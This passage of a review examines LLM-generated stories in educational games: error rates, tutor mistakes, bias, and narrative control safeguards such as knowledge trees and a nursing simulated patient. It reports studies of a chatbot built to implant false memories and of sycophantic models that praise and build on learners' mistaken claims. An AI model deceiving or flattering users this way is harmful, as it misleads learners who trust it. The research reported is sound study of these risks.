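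This result is only partly reassuring for serious games. Players can ignore the name of an ocean in a sea story, but in the triage game they use the facts to decide whom to isolate and what to ask. The game draws their attention to the details that readers of ordinary fiction skim over. Designers also want players to treat some of the fiction as fact, although people usually keep the two separate in memory. *Memory of Fictional Information* points out that people need this separation because they use remembered facts to make decisions.

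### Chatbots that plant false memories

Unlike a page of text, a character in conversation can respond to what the player believes. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) studied this in simulated witness interviews about a crime. One group answered misleading questions in a survey, a second answered them in a conversation with a scripted chatbot, and a third talked to an LLM chatbot. A control group received no misleading questions. The researchers counted how many of five false details each person came to remember.

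The survey planted an average of 1.08 of the five details, or about 22%. The scripted chatbot misled people no more than the survey did. The LLM chatbot misled users 36.4% of the time, about three times the control group's rate, and left them more confident in their false memories. The conversation lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, about as long as a short game.

The chat format alone was therefore not the problem. A likely explanation is that a generative chatbot can accept a mistaken answer, praise it and build on it, as the sycophantic mentor does when the player suggests touch. People more interested in crime investigations were more susceptible, so enthusiasm for a game's subject may not make players more careful. But the researchers designed this chatbot to mislead, whereas a game character usually errs by accident and may not repeat the same false detail. The experiment also measured memories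 of an event rather than knowledge about the world.

### Tutors that make mistakes

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied a situation closer to that of a pupil with a learning goal. They built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants, college students and adults, could consult an online textbook and search the web. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for using it.

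On average, learners had about a 15% chance of correctly reporting an error. Those who met errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% on the same problems for those who didn't. Learners could use the chatbot while they practised, so some of this difference may come from copying wrong answers and not from lasting misunderstanding. Li and colleagues conclude that undetected errors harmed learning and lowered learners' confidence in their own ability. The study was quasi-experimental (it lacked full random assignment), but the gap is too large to dismiss. Because the researchers planted the errors, the finding doesn't depend on how often a particular model makes them.

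Many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This check fails when someone knows little or is already mistaken. Others assumed the chatbot knew better. Participants who trusted it less caught more errors. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots caught fewer, which is a concern for games like Tahmasbi's slang adventure, whose players are all learning English. The errors lowered practice scores more among women and among people with less prior knowledge.

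Prior knowledge thus helped people using a tutor but not those reading the stories in Fazio and colleagues' experiment. Someone solving a statistics problem has to judge whether the explanation makes sense, whereas a reader can follow a plot without doing so. A game probably falls between the two, depending on whether the player has to use a fact or only hears it in passing.

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, obtained a result that seems to contradict Li's. They randomly assigned 252 learners to receive accurate feedback, feedback that was wrong half the time, feedback that was always wrong, or no feedback on 12 mathematics problems. Learners with accurate feedback improved significantly more than those with none, and so did learners whose feedback was always wrong. The learners whose feedback was always wrong were also more confused and spent longer on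 the task. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder about the problems.

Errors can therefore prompt reflection, but several conditions were unusually favourable. Learners can check a calculation by working through it, which isn't possible for a claim about the cause of malaria. The test used the same questions before and after the feedback, so it did not show whether learners could apply the method to new problems. Learners also soon notice when a tutor is always wrong. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant gain, although this alone doesn't prove that occasional errors are worse than constant ones. A game built on a good model makes occasional errors among many correct statements, so players have more reason to trust it than a tutor that is always wrong.

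Whether an error is noticeable also depends on its type. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), an evaluation of generated feedback on statistics exams, describes a question about dog and cat owners for which the model invented birds and fish. Students would probably notice this and lose some time. In other cases the model confused an ordinal variable, whose categories have an order, with one whose categories have none. The researchers expect convincing but wrong explanations like these to do more lasting harm, though they did not test students' learning. In the triage game, a sudden change in a patient's name resembles the first type of error, and the mentor's remark about touch resembles the second.

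Wrong guidance can also affect coursework. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), learners used an LLM for assignments in Python programming and game theory, the mathematics of strategic decisions. The model was less accurate in game theory, and its errors there sometimes changed the learners' final answers.

Developers could make a character sound less certain, but this has drawbacks. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Because the chatbot sounded uncertain about everything, learners couldn't tell from its tone which answers to distrust, and some stopped using it without putting more effort into the material. Shorter replies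 helped learners detect faulty logic but did not lead them to consult other sources more often.

A general warning that a tutor could make mistakes unexpectedly led pupils to ask it for more help. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) studied 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 in Tokyo who practised equations with Maddox, a cartoon fox. Some were told in writing that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The rest were told only to pay careful attention to his messages. Pupils who received the warning asked Maddox for about 45% more hints (1.09 per step compared with 0.75) but made no fewer errors. Maddox never made a mistake, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning would have helped pupils catch one. Cancelled classes prevented a comparison of test scores.

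### Stereotypes, beliefs and ambitions

A false fact can do harm in one sentence, but the harm of a bias depends on how much of the pattern a player actually sees. Suppose the triage model makes patients from one ethnic group careless 60% of the time and others 20%, and a player treats one patient from each group:

Chance of a contrast that fits the stereotype = 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%

Chance of the opposite contrast = 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%

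Almost half the players would see a careless patient from the first group and a careful one from the other, while 44% would see no contrast. Each player sees only a single example, but across a year of students, most of the contrasts would show the first group as the careless one. The differences in Muthukumarana's bedtime stories are much smaller.

It is uncertain whether players would generalise from such an anecdote. The experiments on false facts used explicit statements, but a story about one careless patient makes no explicit claim about his ethnic group. In the Vanderbilt experiment, repetition made explicit claims more believable at every age. Repetition might also strengthen a stereotype that a child meets in several games, but this is an extrapolation.

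Stories can affect how people see themselves. In *Empowering Stories*, readers who became absorbed in a story with a strong main character afterwards believed more firmly that they could control events. If generated stories give boys more heroes who take the initiative, girls may miss some of this benefit. However, the experiment did not compare boys with girls or measure ambitions.

A game can also treat some players differently from others. Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025), in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, review 70 empirical studies of LLMs in education. They cite evidence that models give more confident or positive assessments when a prompt contains a man's name, and they warn that such bias can undermine students' self-perception and motivation. They are warning about educational tools in general, not reporting a measured effect of stories. The warning would apply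 most directly to games like Reverie and En-join, in which a model judges what the player writes. A girl who repeatedly gets less positive feedback than a boy for the same answers could come to doubt her own ability, which is more personal than meeting a stereotype about a fictional patient.

A short game can change players' attitudes if its designers intend it to. *Effectiveness of Digital Serious Games on Knowledge and Attitudes* (2026) combines randomised trials that mostly compared public health games with conventional teaching. Single-session games improved attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations and knowledge by 0.43. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.30 puts the average player ahead of about 62% of the comparison group. Games with several sessions had larger effects, at 0.53 for attitudes and 0.76 for knowledge.

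These figures are better treated as a rough upper limit on the effect of accidental bias than as an estimate of it. The designers of these games built them around a health message, whereas a stereotype in a generated story shares the player's attention with the rest of the plot. Results also varied so much that a new game could plausibly have no effect on attitudes, or even a negative one. A single slightly biased session is therefore unlikely to change a child's ambitions much. Many such sessions, or one vivid character like the Maria who can't read her own language, are more concerning.

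### Who would correct the error?

Teachers can undo some of the harm after play. *Debriefing works* reports that participants believed invented news stories less after a debriefing. That result supports correction in general, but the researchers had written the false stories themselves, so they knew exactly what to retract. When a model generates a game's story during play, the teacher first has to find out what was wrong.

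Pupils may not raise the matter themselves. A teacher in *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), an interview study about LLMs in education, described children who bring misconceptions from ChatGPT to class because "the computer said it". Access to sources may not solve this, since Li's participants had a textbook and the internet and still missed most errors. Players have even less reason to look something up, because that interrupts the story.

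The number of different errors in a class matters too. Suppose each of 30 pupils meets one error and has a 15% chance of noticing and reporting it, the rate for Li's adults. If all 30 meet the same error, which can happen when a developer generates the story before play, the chance that at least one pupil reports it is:

1 − 0.85³⁰ ≈ 99%

The teacher can then correct it for everyone. If live generation gives each pupil a different error, the teacher can expect to hear about four or five of them (30 × 0.15 = 4.5), and the other 25 or so will go uncorrected. Children without a cash bonus might well report fewer. The calculation also depends on pupils noticing errors independently, which would not hold for a mistake that nobody in the class knows enough to question.

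## How does giving players more freedom affect accuracy and learning goals?

Errors are easier to correct in a story finished before play, but such a story can respond only to actions its designers foresaw. Generating the story during play lets a pupil try anything, but designers lose some control over what happens next, including whether the pupil reaches the part that teaches.

### Why designers want players to be free

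Much of the case for player autonomy rests on self-determination theory, Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's theory of motivation. It holds that people do an activity for its own sake when it meets three needs: autonomy (acting willingly), competence (feeling capable) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Autonomy in this sense is compatible with rules, since a pupil who understands why a laboratory requires goggles can wear them willingly. Game researchers more often speak of agency, which stresses the other part of player autonomy, the actual power to affect what happens.

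In *The agency effect*, Taub, Sawyer and colleagues (2020) connect agency to this theory and cite an experiment in which preschool children paid more attention to material on a computer when they controlled it. They also cite a review by Wouters and colleagues that found educational games taught more than conventional lessons but were no more motivating. The lack of extra motivation may be because teachers usually decide what pupils play and when.

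*The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found both benefits and drawbacks in letting players talk freely with game characters. The study randomly assigned 130 young adults to two versions of a game about organising a campus festival, with 65 in each. In one version, players chose from prepared lines and the characters gave scripted answers. In the other, players typed what they liked and GPT-4.1-mini answered.

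| Average rating | Scripted | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of autonomy | 5.07 | 5.74 |
| Effort of expressing oneself | 3.60 | 4.75 |
| Ease of use | 6.10 | 5.41 |
| Trust in the characters | 5.85 | 5.47 |
| Overall experience | 5.82 | 5.65 |

The difference in overall experience could easily be due to chance. Greater autonomy improved the experience, but lower trust and ease of use cancelled the benefit. Free text also required more mental effort in all seven parts of the game, and effort spent on phrasing a question is not available for learning. Because players who typed always received generated replies, it is unclear which of the two caused the extra effort. The game was also designed for entertainment, and the experiment did not measure learning.

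For some lessons, though, free text has an advantage unrelated to motivation, because it tests whether players think of the right question themselves. If "Ask about travel" appears on a menu in the triage game, players don't have to think of asking, which is the skill they were supposed to learn. Free text can also reveal misconceptions that the designers didn't think to include as options.

### The narrative paradox

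Researchers call the conflict between a player's freedom and an author's plot the narrative paradox, and it is much older than LLMs. *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative* (Clerc, Sallak and colleagues, 2026) points out that writers on the subject use "agency" to mean either the ability to do whatever one wants at any time or the satisfying power to take meaningful actions and see their results. A chatbot easily provides the first without the second. A story author interviewed for *Elsewise* (2026), which presents a tool for writing LLM-driven stories, said a player "can play endlessly, but there is no plot progression".

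Games differ in how they balance player freedom with control over the story. In *Detroit: Become Human*, Zeng's example of firm control, players' choices lead to different scenes and endings, but writers scripted all of them. The text adventure in Peng, Quaye and colleagues (2024), *Player-Driven Emergence in LLM-Driven Game Narrative*, lets players talk freely with characters voiced by GPT-4, but conventional code decides what actions do and, for example, rejects an attempt to wear a water bucket. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), one model writes a plot in advance around a fixed set of facts and arguments, and a second model improvises each turn from that plot. *AI Dungeon*, at the least controlled end, generates the story directly as text and keeps no separate record of the state of its world.

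Clerc and colleagues measured the effect of different levels of control in a small version of Little Red Riding Hood. The player is the hunter, who kills the wolf in the key scene after it has swallowed the girl or her grandmother. Killing the wolf too early skips this scene. The study compared three versions of the story manager, the program that decides what happens after each player request. The permissive version invented new actions to fit the requests. The scripted version carried out only actions planned in advance. The third version was also scripted, but blocked any action that would leave the story stuck. GPT-5 mini played the hunter 100 times with each version.

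| Manager | Requests carried out | Share of events the system chose | Runs with the key scene | Runs that reached an ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 49% | 33% | 42% | 41% |
| Scripted | 11% | 48% | 61% | 88% |
| Scripted, blocks dead ends | 19% | 83% | All, by design | All, by design |

Under the permissive manager, 58% of players missed the key scene, so they would have missed the lesson if that scene had contained it. The scripted manager turned down almost nine requests in ten, which few human players would tolerate for long. Tighter control doesn't always mean that fewer requests succeed, since the strictest manager carried out more of them than the ordinary scripted one. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (2026) ran similar simulations with other designs, none of which was best at everything. A manager that rescued stories from dead ends reduced the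 player's agency from 0.44 to 0.27 on a scale up to 1. One that let the characters pursue their own plans raised it to 0.68 but strayed furthest from what the story's authors intended.

These figures count what happened to a simulated player's requests, so they are weak evidence of how free a person would feel. Fisher, Siler and Ware (2025) studied human players in *Structure, Agency, and Improvisation in Human-Led Digital Interactive Narrative Exercises*. They paired students anonymously, one as an adventurer and the other as game master, and let them communicate only through actions in the game. During play, both rated how well the events fitted together and how free they felt to make meaningful choices. In the 30 sessions with ratings, players who found the story better structured also tended to feel freer, with a correlation of about 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

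A firm plot and a sense of freedom can go together. The correlation between players' ratings of the two doesn't prove that structure causes the feeling of freedom, since a player who is enjoying the session may rate everything highly. One player reported a positive sense of agency after taking only one action, a short journey. Still, if structure generally made players feel restricted, the two ratings should have moved in opposite directions.

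### What players do with a text box

Letting players type anything creates three risks for a lesson. First, players can lead the story off the subject. A trainee in the triage game might ask the senior nurse about snakebites, and the model will probably answer although the designers supplied no facts about them. Even if every answer is correct, the session may end before the trainee has examined the feverish man.

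Second, players can supply false premises, and sycophancy makes a model likely to build on them. A menu limits this risk because the designers have written every line the player can say. A text box lets pupils express their own misconceptions, so the game can detect them but may also confirm them.

Third, players can skip the steps they are meant to learn from. If the triage patient's instructions contain his diagnosis, a player may get it out of him by insisting, and so reach the right answer without practising how to take a history. Ma and colleagues' simulated player, which kept trying to jump ahead in film plots, was an extreme case, but impatient pupils will do this too.

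Peng and colleagues' game shows that players can enjoy freedom in a story without achieving the goal, which matters more in teaching than in entertainment. Its 28 players repeatedly relived a day in a village, trying to find and defuse a bomb. Playing for an hour each, they produced 43 distinct turns in the story that the designers had not planned, most often new ways of getting information out of the characters. Peng and colleagues regard these as ideas that designers could build into the game. Although 25 players enjoyed themselves, only six defused the bomb. About 14% said that characters gave information away too easily, while 10% found characters repetitive, in some cases because they were too guarded. If defusing the bomb had been the learning goal, 22 players would not have reached it.

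### A suspect who gives clues in order

*Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games*, by Rahmati and Zhao, is the most direct test of tighter control. Thirty-three people, mostly students in technical subjects, interrogated the suspect in a missing-person case by typing questions. Each played two versions for 20 minutes, in random order.

In one version, a single model played Gale from a long set of instructions. In the other, the designers stored the story in a knowledge tree, a hierarchy of clues. Each entry contains a statement and records whether it is true or one of Gale's lies, whether the player knows it yet, which other entries contradict it and which become available after it. Three models then worked on every reply:

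1. The first compared the player's question with the clues currently available and picked the best match, or none.
2. The second wrote Gale's answer around that clue.
3. The third checked whether the answer had clearly conveyed the clue. If it had, the program marked the clue as known and opened the ones below it.

Players could see the tree on a board, with question marks in place of undiscovered clues. When they connected two clues that contradicted each other, Gale relented in a prewritten scene and the next phase began. He confessed only at the end of the fourth phase.

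Gale is supposed to lie, so Rahmati and Zhao could not count every false statement as a hallucination. They counted claims outside the script that contradicted it, broke the logic of the story or sent the player after clues that did not exist. Harmless inventions, such as a hobby, did not count. By this definition, 17.80% of the single model's replies contained a critical hallucination, compared with 6.27% of the replies in the version with the tree. That is a reduction of about 65%, and it is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The published percentages for each type of error correspond to these numbers:

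| Type of error | Single model | Three models and tree |
|---|---|---|
| Invented alibi | 88 | 13 |
| Invented person, place or lead | 42 | 27 |
| Contradiction of the physical setting | 15 | 2 |
| Garbled text or leaving the role | 5 | 0 |
| Accepting a player's false claim | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 152 | 49 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer invented alibis, because the tree usually gave Gale's model a specific lie to tell. Invented leads fell much less, and the model accepted more of players' false claims, though the numbers are small. Across 33 players, the average was 4.6 critical errors per session with the single model and 1.5 with the tree, so a typical player of the controlled version would still encounter at least one.

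The second main result is that players could skip steps with the single model. Ten of the 33 players obtained a full confession from it, after about 34 exchanges on average, generally by bluffing or changing the terms of the conversation without working through the clues. No player obtained a full confession with the tree.

That zero is less impressive than it looks, because the designers had locked the confession behind four phases and no player completed them. Of the 33 players, 11 found three contradictions, the most anyone found, and nine found none. The lock worked as designed, but no player of that version solved the case in 20 minutes. In a lesson of the same length, a similar lock could keep the whole class from reaching the final explanation.

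Control also made the conversation less natural. The second model had to keep Gale defensive while making him reveal the chosen clue in the same reply. When the clue was only loosely related to the question, Gale blurted it out, sometimes after wrongly claiming that the detective had mentioned it first. Players complained about this most. Some who wanted to play an interrogator also disliked having to keep looking at the board, and a few of them preferred the single model.

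The two versions did not differ significantly on any of the nine survey questions after correction for multiple comparisons. Players gave the tree version higher ratings for a sense of progress, but that difference may be chance. They rated the single model's memory and consistency about as highly as the tree version's, although the single model made three times as many critical errors. The players didn't know the script, so they could hardly recognise an invented alibi. Pupils new to a subject are in the same position, so player satisfaction is a poor check on accuracy.

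The experiment can't show which component produced the result, because the two versions told different stories and only one had the board, which probably encouraged players to look for contradictions rather than trick the suspect. All the models were copies of Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, and a stronger model might need less help. The game was also made for entertainment and its plot depends on withholding information, whereas a patient in a training game usually has no reason to hide anything.

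### Steering the player through the story

A lock is crude, and human game masters use subtler methods. Fisher and colleagues distinguish two responses to an action that would upset the plot. The manager can accommodate the action by finding another route to the ending, for instance by giving a dead character's role to someone else. Or it can intervene by changing the action's result, for instance by making the player's attack miss.

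Suppose a player in the triage game types "I send the feverish man home" before asking him anything. The game could react in several ways:

| Response | What the player sees | Problem for the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "You can't do that." | The player doesn't learn why |
| New information | An airline tag on the man's bag | The hint may give away the answer |
| A character's objection | The mentor asks what the player has ruled out | The model may say too much, or something false |
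| Consequences | The man returns that evening, much sicker | The game must portray the illness correctly |

A bare refusal is the easiest to control, but it gives the player no reason within the story and tends to feel like a fault in the program. Consequences fit this lesson best because they show why the question mattered, but they also require the model to invent the most. If the man returns an hour later with symptoms that malaria doesn't cause, the game teaches the player something false about the disease while correcting the original mistake. The designers could write the consequences of the most important mistakes in advance and let the model choose only the wording.

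Players often follow a light hint. Fisher and colleagues' game masters could report that the adventurer's stomach was growling, which had no effect under the game's rules. In 8 of the 10 sessions where they did this while food was available, the player ate it. A refusal can also become part of the story. When a game master ruled that an attempt to steal a guard's sword had failed, the guard could arrest the thief, giving the player a new situation to deal with. Players' sense of agency sometimes fell after such setbacks but often recovered quickly once they had another way forward.

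Hidden tricks risk reducing players' sense of agency. In two sessions, it fell after players unknowingly drank a poisoned invisibility potion, but poisoned food had no such effect in two others. Fisher and colleagues suggest that expectations made the difference, though there were very few cases.

Another method is to deliver the lesson wherever the player goes. The game master in Tahmasbi and colleagues' English game uses the target slang in every phase, so a student who explores an unexpected path still hears it. In the triage game, the man with malaria could be in whichever bed the player visits first. The player wouldn't notice, and Taub and colleagues observe that students can feel a high degree of agency even over actions that turn out to be impossible. But two pupils who compare sessions afterwards might notice, and may then wonder which of their other choices mattered.

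### How much freedom helps people learn

The best evidence on learning comes from *Crystal Island*, an educational game without an LLM whose story resembles the triage game. The player investigates an outbreak of disease at a research station by talking to patients, reading about microbes and testing objects in a laboratory. Taub and colleagues randomly assigned 138 college students to three versions:

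- 68 students could explore the island freely.
- 38 had to visit the buildings in a fixed order and could not leave one until they had read everything and talked to everyone in it. After this tour, they could move between the buildings as they wished.
- 32 watched a video of an expert playing.

Students on the fixed route improved most on a microbiology test. Their advantage was statistically significant over the video group but only marginal over the free explorers. The video group found the game less interesting and showed less joy, confusion and frustration. Nguyen and colleagues (2018) describe an earlier analysis of the same experiment, in which students on the fixed route also submitted more wrong diagnoses, though this evidently didn't prevent them from learning more.

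The fixed route reduced students' freedom and also made them read every book and poster, which free explorers could skip. Making sure that players see the material may therefore matter more than the order in which they see it. Free exploration posed no risk to accuracy because people had written all the text on the island. If an LLM had generated the characters' lines during play, free explorers might have encountered invented facts as well as missed real ones.

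Studies of tutoring software also support sharing control between the student and the system. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) cites research in which students chose how the software would present the next task, and the system overruled them only when it disagreed. This worked better than leaving every choice to the student or to the system. But those studies mainly measured learning and did not establish how often the system overruled students. A system that overrules most choices leaves students little freedom, even if their scores improve.

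The evidence on letting players freely ask an LLM questions in a teaching game is much weaker. *WIP: Enhancing Game-Based Learning with AI-Driven Peer Agents* (2025) describes a pilot in which students scored 39.2% on a test before play. Afterwards they scored 45.7% on modules where they could ask an LLM-driven character questions and 24.4% on modules with characters they could not question. The second kind of module is unlikely to have made students forget so much. The modules covered different material and had different test questions, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether asking questions helps.

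Designers can vary how much freedom players have within a game. Players in Hsu and colleagues' study thought typing suited casual chat and building relationships, and found it least suitable for moving boxes with a character, where a few commands were enough. Zeng similarly recommends leaving optional conversations open while tightly controlling the main plot. An educational game may need to reverse this advice in places. In the triage game, taking the patient's history is the central scene, but free text is most useful there because players are learning to ask the right questions. Other actions, such as ordering a blood test, could use a button.

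### When a limit gives players more choice

In one session with the single model, Gale claimed to have stopped at a 24-hour depot on the edge of town, but the script contains no depot. A player acting as the detective could have asked anything about it and received a fluent answer each time, but none of the answers could have helped solve the case. The freedom to ask any question did not enable the player to choose well, because the choice depended on a clue that the model had made up.

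Limiting what characters can invent therefore takes little freedom from the player and makes the player's decisions matter. In the triage game, the designers can set the man's trip, symptoms and test results and still let the player ask about them in any words and any order. The player must also be free not to ask, because a game that prevents every mistake can't show who has learned the lesson or let players see what their mistakes lead to.

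Limits on the order of events are harder to justify. A trainee who asks about travel in the first sentence has done what the game is meant to teach. If the patient has to evade the question until a later phase, the trainee is penalized for competence, which is another of the needs in self-determination theory. A lesson only needs some sign that the player has done the reasoning, not the suspense of a detective story. For example, the game could require players to give a reason before ordering the malaria test, and let those with a good reason order it immediately.

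Self-determination theory suggests asking whether players would accept a limit if they knew the reason for it. Most would presumably accept that a patient's medical history can't change to suit them, but they would have no reason to accept a model that keeps offering girls the nurse's role and boys the surgeon's.

Players can judge a limit only if they know about it. Fisher and colleagues adopt the view that people experience agency when the system supports the actions they want to take. An empty text box suggests that it supports everything. The triage game could tell players at the start that they may question anyone about the patients but that the staff won't discuss other subjects. Players would then be less likely to mistake the senior nurse's refusal to talk about snakebites for a malfunction, or to keep rephrasing the question.

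## Which technical safeguards make the stories more accurate, and by how much?

Even players who know what they may ask the senior nurse can get a wrong answer from her. To prevent that, developers can give the model better material, restrict what it may write, or check the text afterwards. Checking is easiest when the model writes the story before play, because nobody is waiting for a reply and developers can discard any text that fails.

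### Stories checked before play

SINE, the pipeline behind the text adventures about JPEG compression, relies almost entirely on automatic checks. Rogosch and Schrader (2026), in *Automated Generation and Evaluation of Interactive-Fiction Serious Games with Open-Weight LLMs*, tested it with models such as Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. It works in five steps:

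1. A program assembles a seed by drawing stations (places the player will visit) and multiple-choice questions from a pool on one topic. Each question has a fixed label and a fixed place in the order, so that software can find it again later.
2. The model receives the seed and writes the whole game as a script. Rogosch and Schrader compared three prompts. One asked for the script straight away, one let the model plan first if that seemed useful, and one required a plan.
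3. In a fourth setup, the program also restricts the model's output with a grammar, a formal description of what a valid script looks like. At each step it rules out every word fragment that would break the grammar, and the model picks from the rest.
4. Ordinary software then runs three tests. The script must compile, meaning that it turns into a working game. A player must be able to get from the beginning to the end. And the questions must still match the seed word for word.
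5. If a test fails, a repair agent (an LLM with the task of fixing the script) revises it, and the tests run again.

Across 240 seeds, the best configurations passed all three tests in about 68% to 86% of cases. Repair helped considerably. The grammar did not consistently help models that had already planned, perhaps because a script can be grammatical and still contain a dead end or an altered question. Larger seeds failed more often, and Rogosch and Schrader link this closely to changes in the teaching content. They can't tell whether the extra stations or the extra questions caused this, because both increased together.

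Developers can regenerate the 14% to 32% of stories that fail, so no pupil has to play one. If every attempt had an independent 68% chance of passing, three attempts would produce at least one usable story about 97% of the time (1 − 0.32³). The success rate will be lower for difficult seeds, where the failures cluster.

More importantly for accuracy, a story can pass all three tests and still contain errors. If SINE generated a lesson about malaria, the question "How does malaria spread?" and the answer "through mosquito bites" could remain unchanged while a nurse in the next room tells the player that it spreads by touch. A story would also pass if the teacher had put a wrong answer in the seed, because the software compares the game only with the seed. On the other hand, the test rejects a question that the model has reworded correctly. Rogosch and Schrader chose this strictness to prevent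 unnoticed changes and propose adding a comparison of meaning.

The filters can also miss breaks in coherence. In Rogosch and Schrader's later pilot with players, a story that had passed the filters "teleported" someone from a museum to a radio station. Requiring models to plan may help. In a spot check of SINE's scripts, models that had to plan wrote separate scenes for moving between rooms more often, whereas models that could choose whether to plan more often went straight from task to task. Reaching the end of a story also doesn't show that a player has learned anything. In the example that Rogosch and Schrader publish, a wrong answer leads to another try, so a player can finish by guessing. They describe their tests as prerequisites for a good game rather than evidence of learning.

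### Stories about depression and climate change

The seeds in SINE contain short questions with definite answers. It is harder to keep a story about a condition like depression accurate this way, because the story can misrepresent the condition without containing a false sentence.

*College Tales* (Sousa, Campos and Bala, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to generate a story about a university student with depression and asked five mental health professionals to play it. The model's instructions drew on the DSM-5, a standard psychiatric manual, but the professionals found that the story left out important symptoms, such as not wanting to get out of bed and neglecting personal hygiene. They also found recovery far too easy. In one session the student talked to a friend and was part of the group from then on, and in another the first attempt at keeping a journal brought immediate relief. The model labelled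 one professional's ending as good, but the professional disagreed. The model also broke simpler rules, such as those on the number of scenes and the characters' names.

In *Leveraging LLM Generated Narratives in Visual Novel Games for Mental Health Literacy*, Sousa (2025) rewrote the instructions for the next version to ask for explicit symptoms, setbacks as well as progress, and other characters who could help or hurt. Sousa also gave the model example scenes and a fixed data format for its replies. Each story was to have 20 scenes: twelve of plain narrative, seven with a choice of three actions, and an ending. The model still writes each scene during play, but after entering a name and gender the player only presses buttons, so they can't introduce a false claim the way the player with the imaginary key did.

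Twenty-eight students played this version. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average score for misconceptions about depression fell from 1.81 before play to 1.63 immediately afterwards, and was 1.66 a week later. The immediate drop was statistically significant, but the smaller drop measured a week later was not, once Sousa had corrected for multiple comparisons. Knowledge of depression hardly changed (4.16 before and 4.18 after), probably because it was already high. The study had no control group, so some of the drop in misconceptions may come from answering the same questions twice.

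These scores are weak evidence of how accurate the scenes were. Sousa compared the generated stories with the instructions and found nothing unexpected, but that only checks whether the model followed the instructions, not whether the stories were clinically accurate. The stories also left out suicide deliberately. Some of the professionals had urged Sousa to include it because suicide risk is part of depression, but Sousa kept the ban, judging that the danger of the model writing something harmful outweighed the benefit. The ban left a gap in the lesson, which a designer could fill by writing a scene about suicide by hand.

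Research on climate games has paid even less attention to accuracy. *Generating and Evaluating VN Narratives on Climate Change* compared two ChatGPT stories for a visual novel, a game that consists mostly of text and still pictures. One prompt contained keywords about the subject and the other gave no guidance. The paper evaluated the stories on coherence, inspiration, readability, word complexity and fluency. A story could do well on all five and still make the common mistake of blaming global warming on the hole in the ozone layer.

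In *The Role of Large Language Model-Generated Stories in the Narrative Experience* (Gürsesli, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 50 people played one of two versions of a climate visual novel, one generated from a prompt with keywords and the other from a prompt without them. Players found the version without keywords easier to engage with, but satisfaction was about the same in both groups. Steering a model towards a subject may therefore make its story less absorbing, although the comparison involved only one game. Keywords are also a very weak form of grounding, because they give the model a subject but no facts about it.

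*SceneCraft* (Kumaran and Min, 2026) describes a tool that gives educators more control by splitting the work into stages. The model writes an outline, breaks it into scenes, writes the dialogue, and then turns everything into a script for a 3D game. Educators can change the prompts and the results along the way. In one example, the player investigates a mysterious illness on a fish farm by interviewing farmers, gathering clues and testing hypotheses. The tool records which scenes depend on others, so players can encounter some events in different orders without skipping anything a later scene requires.

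Correcting a mistake in the outline is much easier than finding it in forty lines of finished dialogue. But SceneCraft's own checks cover things such as whether the characters fit into a location, and it doesn't add curriculum goals by itself, so accuracy depends on the educator who approves each stage. Kumaran and Min give no error rate.

### A simulated patient in Hong Kong

Live generation leaves no time for such approval. The best measurements of the alternatives come from a real game that closely resembles the hypothetical triage game. *Large Language Model–Powered AI-Assisted Simulated Patient for Nursing Education* (Chan, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which nursing students in Hong Kong question a patient in Cantonese by typing or speaking, and GPT-4o writes the patient's replies. The team and clinical educators wrote eight cases, which outside experts reviewed. Each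 script lists the patient's symptoms, when they began, the medical history, any relevant travel, and what a patient would not know.

Students used Version 1 in February 2025. It sometimes gave different answers to the same question, spoke as a nurse instead of a patient, or revealed information that students were supposed to work out. The team then made several changes to how the game uses the model:

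- It put more of the approved case into the model's instructions.
- It added two or three example dialogues per case, to show how the patient talks and what he can say.
- It told the model to remain the patient, not to add clinical details, and not to reveal the diagnosis or how urgent the case is.
- It improved the handling of the conversation so far. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the game has to send the earlier exchanges along with each new question.
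- It lowered the temperature, the setting for randomness, from 0.5 to 0.3.
- It adjusted a safety filter that had been blocking harmless questions in Cantonese, such as why the patient had come to see a doctor.

To compare the versions, the researchers used 16 questions about a malaria case and nine about a patient with neutropenic fever, a fever in someone with too few neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. Some questions were routine, while others were meant to draw the model out of its role or get it to reveal hidden information. The researchers asked each version every question in five separate sessions, which produced 125 replies per version. Two raters compared every reply with the script and counted it as inconsistent if it contradicted the script or added medically important information.

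Inconsistent replies fell from 78 of 125 (62.4%) to 21 of 125 (16.8%). The breakdown shows what improved:

| Type of error | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking as a nurse, doctor or assistant | 17 | 2 |
| Revealing hidden information | 7 | 0 |
| Mistaking a question for a request for hidden information | 5 | 0 |
| Contradicting a symptom | 16 | 4 |
| Adding a symptom | 11 | 6 |
| Wrong timeline | 9 | 5 |
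| Wrong travel or medical history | 7 | 4 |
| Inventing details of the setting | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 78 | 21 |

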